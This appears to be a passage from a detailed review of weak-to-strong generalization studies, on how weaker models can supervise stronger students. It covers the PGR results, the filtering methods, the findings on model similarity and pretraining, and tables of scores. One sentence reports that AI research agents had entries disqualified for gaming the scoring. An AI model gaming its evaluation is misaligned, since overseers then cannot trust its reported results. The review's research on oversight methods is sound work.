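Their method also filters by agreement, but it compares the supervisor's own answers with each other. The supervisor solves each problem ten times, and the team keeps the most common answer if it appears often enough. After training on these solutions, the student attempts the discarded problems, and the team keeps the student's consistent answers. They then retrain the original strong model on both sets.

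| Supervisor → student | Task | Supervisor (%) | Naive student (%) | Two-stage student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Naive PGR | Two-stage PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | GSM8K | 74.80 | 75.20 | 81.50 | 80.36 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | GSM8K | 48.36 | 62.39 | 72.94 | 75.66 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 0.66 | 1.27 |

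In the first row, PGR rises from 7% to 120%. The student can pass the ceiling if the models' solutions are better training material than the dataset's own. But it did so by only 1.1 points, or 15 of 1,319 questions. Because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was 5.6 points, each point in the student's score changed PGR by about 18 percentage points. The student's score of 81.5% was also the best from 16 combinations of filter settings, which scored between 79.4% and 81.5% on the same test questions.

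The DeepSeek pair on GSM8K is more informative because its gap was 27 points. The full method recovered 90% of the gap, and naive training recovered half. Naive training's 14-point gain is far larger than any in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so imitating written solutions does not always fail. The supervisors' clearer answers may partly explain the larger gain, but the students also differed. On MATH, Shi and colleagues rescored the DeepSeek models on all 5,000 test problems instead of 500, and the PGR of their best student fell from 1.27 to 1.07. This suggests that a PGR estimated from 500 questions can be off by about 0.2.

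Filtering for consistent answers removes many of the harder problems, because a weak supervisor is consistent mainly on easy ones. When Shi and colleagues required all ten of the Llama 3 supervisor's answers to agree on MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. A student trained on them scored 22.6%, below its supervisor. The best first-stage setting required 70% agreement, and the student scored 34.4%. The supervisor's limits therefore affect the student even when its labels are nearly all correct, because they determine which problems the student sees. The second stage is meant to add back some of the harder problems.

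Written reasoning can also help the student. When the supervisor gave only final answers on GSM8K, the student scored 13.64%, about a point below its supervisor, even though the ceiling for that format was 30.93%. The final answer to an open-ended problem gives the student very little to learn from, while a worked solution at least shows how to break the problem into steps.

### Long reasoning with wrong answers

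Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, studied longer reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to write such traces through reinforcement learning, and the students were larger Qwen2.5 models without this training. The study also used a different ceiling, the same student's score after its own reinforcement learning, so the share of the gap recovered is not directly comparable with the PGRs above.

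On MATH, a supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% before training. After training on all the supervisor's traces, the student scored 71.2%, which recovered 58% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling of 80.2%. The paper's headline figure of 94% comes from a student that trained only on traces with correct answers and scored 79.0%. Selecting those traces requires knowing the correct answers, so the 58% is the relevant result for weak supervision.

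Yuan and colleagues also trained a student only on the traces that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 70.2%, ten points more than before training and one point less than the student that saw every trace. With a 14-billion-parameter supervisor and a 32-billion-parameter student, the choice of traces made almost no difference, with scores ranging from 83.2% for wrong answers only to 83.8% for correct answers only. These results suggest that the students mainly picked up the habit of reasoning at length. They do not show that students can learn from nonsense, because a trace with a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps. Consistent with the first interpretation, the 7-billion student learned more from the 1.5-billion supervisor than from a 32-billion model without reasoning training, which led to a score of only 67.2%.

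A supervisor can be too weak to help the student. A supervisor with half a billion parameters scored 32.2%, and training on all its traces lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The formula still gives a recovery of 41% because it does not account for a drop from the student's original score. Such drops also occurred in OpenAI's chess experiments.

Reinforcement learning may be a better way to use a weaker model's solutions than imitation. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters scored 10.9% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on unfiltered output from a weaker model, which scored about 4%, raised the student's score to 19.6%. This gain was roughly 73% of the improvement available from ground truth, measured from the student's starting score.

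### Judging answers instead of writing them

The 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for better training methods, included mathematics and code. Its models judged whether a given solution was correct rather than writing their own, and for chat they judged which of two replies was better, so each label was again a choice between two options. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion that had only been pretrained.

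Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 developed their methods on the chat preferences, where their best PGR was 0.97. This figure excludes entries that the team disqualified for gaming the scoring, but it is still partly a product of selection because the agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked.

As a stronger test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, tasks for which the agents had not designed them. They adjusted settings such as the learning rate but left the methods unchanged. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

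The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the most effective method, but according to the technical post, the method tried on Sonnet 4 was a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. This method starts from the untrained student's preference between two replies and estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example. It combines the two into a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

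Wen and colleagues attribute the negligible half-point gain to the untrained model's weak preferences between the production replies, which gave the method little basis for correcting the labels. They suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew because they asked it to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first.

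## Open language models and the size of the gap

OpenAI did not release the pretrained GPT-4 models behind its language results, so other groups have repeated those experiments with open models, whose weights anyone can download. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 text datasets, including those from the original study. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets with a performance gap to recover, so PGR was positive on each.

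EleutherAI's default training already included the confidence loss, with a weight of 0.5, so these runs were not strictly naive. The team also stopped training early, when the student best predicted the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. However, training without the confidence loss did nearly as well, so the loss does not explain the result.

### Attempts to improve on the basic method

EleutherAI then tried to increase the gains, mostly without success. The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels, but two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The team also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Llama's internal activations and used them to make predictions directly, to discard the 10% of weak labels they disagreed with most, and to replace the weak labels altogether. All three uses did worse overall than the basic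 method.

The confidence loss was the only change that showed any promise, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used tests that also account for the size of each difference, and these gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The five losses must therefore have been fairly large compared with the wins. OpenAI's results also suggest a small effect for this pair, since the confidence loss helped most when the size gap was very wide. EleutherAI's rule of thumb is that training computation grows with the square of model size, which implies that Llama 3 8B needed about 256 times as much as Qwen, compared with roughly ten million times for OpenAI's widest gap.

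EleutherAI suggests that the methods failed because basic training already brings out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It compares the process to Bayesian inference, in which a prior belief can outweigh evidence. The weak labels fit the supervisor's flawed rules better than the correct ones, but pretraining has already given the student a stronger prior for the correct rules. The probes and the relabelling were attempts to rely more heavily on that prior.

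Because results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI argues that developers would still have to verify that a model had generalised as intended, using a signal more reliable than the original supervision. Li and Cai prove a version of this claim for simple linear students. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, which differ only in their correct answers. In one, a student's average squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Without some correct answers, no procedure can reliably distinguish the two situations, however much unlabelled data is available.

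### Models that make different mistakes

Results from a single pair of models cannot explain why some datasets produce larger gains than others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues applied EleutherAI's setup to four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. All 180 training runs used the confidence loss, and the average scores give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46.

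More than half the gap remained, which is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's suggestion that basic training already elicits almost everything the model knows. Both could be true if training on ground truth also teaches the ceiling model something new.

Goel and colleagues suspected that students gain more when supervisors know things that they do not. To test this, they measured how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form the measure is

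$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a supervisor and a student each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% and $\kappa$ is 0. The supervisor is right and the student wrong on 16% of all questions. If the models agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and that share falls to 8%, although both are still 80% accurate. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

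The correlation of −0.85 between similarity and the student's improvement over its own untrained score is partly to be expected, because an untrained student that does badly on a task will disagree with a competent supervisor and also has the most room to improve. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation weakens to −0.35, and similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, compared with 72% before the adjustment. A modest relationship remains, but Goel and colleagues note that it does not establish cause. Doing so would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

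The usual ceiling is too low because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. The trained student got some of these right, but it did much better on the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, answering 71.9% of them correctly.

Questions that only the supervisor answered correctly were also much rarer. The averages imply that they made up about 3% of all questions and contributed roughly 1 point to the student's score, while those that only the ceiling model answered correctly made up about 10% and contributed roughly 7 points. Elicitation seems to matter far more than knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Students did learn the supervisor's extra knowledge on the training questions, scoring about equally well on both kinds, but on new questions they more often answered as they would have before training.

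Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two broad collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If a student learns more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes, this trend would make weak-to-strong supervision less effective. Shared mistakes are also harder to detect, because both models give the same wrong answer.

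### Supervisors and students of different sizes

Similarity and accuracy both tend to change with model size, so studies that vary size need careful reading. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* found larger improvements with smaller gaps, but also with larger students. Both findings would follow if a better supervisor and a better student each help. In the comparison behind the second finding, the larger student was 2.3 times the size of its supervisor and the smaller student was twice the size of its supervisor, so the relative gap hardly changed while both supervisor and student became larger.

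The study measures improvement over the untrained student. With a fixed student, a better supervisor usually increases this improvement even as the student's gain over the supervisor shrinks. In the CLIP image test, for example, students with better supervisors scored higher but outperformed those supervisors by less. "Smaller gaps are better" and "wider gaps give larger gains" can therefore describe the same results, depending on the measure. In the study's smallest-gap comparison, the supervisor and student both had 7 billion parameters, which is closer to a model teaching itself.

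The study's method also affects these comparisons. Its students learned to write chat replies, and its scores are win rates against a reference model's replies, averaged over two benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 supervisor scored 22.8, or 37.8 after preference training. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 35.2 before learning from either version. Imitating the original supervisor's replies lowered the student's score to 23.4, close to the supervisor's own. Imitating the preference-trained supervisor's replies gave the student a score of 35.9, still below that supervisor's.

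The study's own method raised the score to 52.7. It compares the weak model before and after preference training, and generates replies by favoring words that the training made more likely. The student first imitates these replies and then learns to prefer them to its own. The reported effects of size come from this method, which produces large gains where simple imitation produces none.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better supervision helps when the student is much larger. They trained several small models in turn, each concentrating on the words that earlier ones had got wrong, and combined their predictions into one supervisor. In one test, the supervisors learned from easy science questions and labelled hard ones. Compared with a single supervisor, the combined supervisors raised the students' accuracy by an average of 3% over all pairs of models. But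 when GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) supervised GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion) or larger models, combining supervisors did not improve the students' accuracy, even though the combined supervisors were themselves more accurate.

The team also tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Quartz, a set of two-choice questions about cause and effect. The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter student with a single supervisor, averaged over three runs. In the random split, the supervisor and student saw similar questions. In the easy-to-hard split, the supervisor was trained on easy questions, and the student was trained and tested on hard ones. The gains and PGR values are calculated from the reported accuracies.

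| Split | Supervisor size | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70M | 49.40 | 50.21 | 73.38 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random | 160M | 51.40 | 51.45 | 73.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Random | 410M | 58.29 | 55.74 | 73.38 | −2.55 | −0.17 |
| Random | 1B | 62.12 | 61.52 | 73.30 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Random | 1.4B | 69.64 | 67.94 | 73.76 | −1.70 | −0.41 |
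| Easy to hard | 70M | 48.85 | 48.85 | 70.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Easy to hard | 160M | 47.49 | 49.40 | 70.20 | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| Easy to hard | 410M | 51.02 | 54.47 | 70.20 | 3.45 | 0.18 |
| Easy to hard | 1B | 54.08 | 58.08 | 73.09 | 4.00 | 0.21 |
| Easy to hard | 1.4B | 59.69 | 62.46 | 73.17 | 2.77 | 0.21 |

About half of the two smallest supervisors' labels were wrong, no better than guessing, so the student had almost nothing to learn from. Its failure at the widest gaps is therefore little evidence about the effect of gap size. The result on the random split is more surprising, because the student also failed to beat the three supervisors that were better than chance. The student trained on labels that named a single answer instead of giving probabilities, which also hurt students in the CLIP test, and it passed through the data five times, which gave it more opportunity to copy errors.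 Neither explains why the student did better on the easy-to-hard split, where the same conditions applied.

With the supervisor fixed at 410 million parameters, increasing the student from 1 billion to 2.8 billion parameters raised the ceiling by 10 points in the random split, but the student's score fell from 56.2% to 55.7%. In the easy-to-hard split, the ceiling rose by 14.3 points and the student's score by 3.8, about a quarter of a point per point of ceiling. That is close to the third of a point in several of the image tests.

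Combining supervisors helped some of these students, sometimes without making the labels more accurate. With 410-million-parameter supervisors in the random split, label accuracy fell from 55.9% to 55.3%, but the 2.8-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.0%. This is one of fifteen pairs, so the result may be partly luck, but it is consistent with Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine its value to a student.

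Parameter count is also a poor guide to capability. Agrawal and colleagues note that Qwen-1.8B had a much higher ceiling than GPT-2-xl, a model of similar size. With newer Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the student did beat its supervisor on Quartz, scoring 84.95% against 81.25%. The ceiling was 88.78%, which gives a PGR of 0.49. However, the student had also trained on the supervisor's correctly labelled half of the data. Training on that half alone gave 83.47%, so the weak labels added only about 1.5 points.

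Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, varied both the teacher's size and its amount of training over a larger grid, though in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They pretrained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens (word fragments), then used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from the actual next token as well as from the teacher's predictions, so the experiment does not test weak supervision alone and has no PGR.

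A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 10 billion tokens lowered the student's average benchmark accuracy by 0.5% compared with ordinary pretraining. A teacher of the same size trained on 30 billion tokens raised it by 1.3%, although it was still smaller and less trained than the student. The largest improvement, 4.3%, came from a teacher of the student's size trained on 300 billion tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same amount gave 2.8%. The weak teachers worked best when their predictions had a low weight in training, probably because also training on the true text limited the effect of their errors.

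Comparisons between model sizes can also depend on how many weak labels the student receives. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple models in which the student has more features than its teacher, and finds that an intermediate number of labels works best. A study that uses the same number of labels for every teacher-student pair may therefore favour some sizes over others.

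### When the effect appears during pretraining

Changing a student's size changes its architecture as well as its knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied only how far pretraining had progressed. Their students were checkpoints, copies saved during pretraining, with 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset of preferences for helpful replies and another for harmless ones. Each student trained for a single pass on 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the team repeated the runs with five random seeds.

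In both families and on both datasets, students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did better than their supervisors, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Pythia students did worse for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, so the effect needed only about the first 3% of pretraining to appear.

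Yao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the correct rule is a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly initialised student starts almost perpendicular to that direction, and training noise overwhelms the small signal that would turn it the right way. Pretraining moves the starting point close enough to the correct direction for the signal to outweigh the noise. The student then improves until the supervisor's consistent errors stop it, which would account for the plateau. In simulations, students whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.7 or more with the correct one outperformed the supervisor, while those starting at 0.1 did not.

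The team found a similar pattern in the language models' activations. Among the first 50 checkpoints, the students did better when a linear classifier trained on correct labels could predict the answers from those activations. How well it could do so explained 44% to about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, and predicted that accuracy better than the pretraining loss did. The link is partly built in, because the students in the main experiment were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen model.

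Yao and colleagues conclude from these results that pretraining is essential for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. In the CIFAR-100 tests, image networks that started without pretraining did beat their supervisors by several points, but they trained all their layers, so they could learn useful features from the images, and their ceilings were well above their supervisors' scores. A barely pretrained Pythia with frozen layers cannot learn new features, so its ceiling may be below the score of a fully pretrained 1-billion-parameter supervisor. This is explicit in the theory, where the randomly initialised model does worse than the supervisor even when it trains on ground truth. The early failures therefore show that an architecture's size alone does not make a student strong, but not that a student which can learn the task needs pretraining to outperform its supervisor.

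Yao and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They regard pretraining as what makes the effect reliable in language models, but not as a requirement for every kind of model. They acknowledge theoretical work in which students gain without pretraining, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), where a larger student can average out the variation between possible teachers. They tested language models only on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and leave mathematical reasoning and code to later work.
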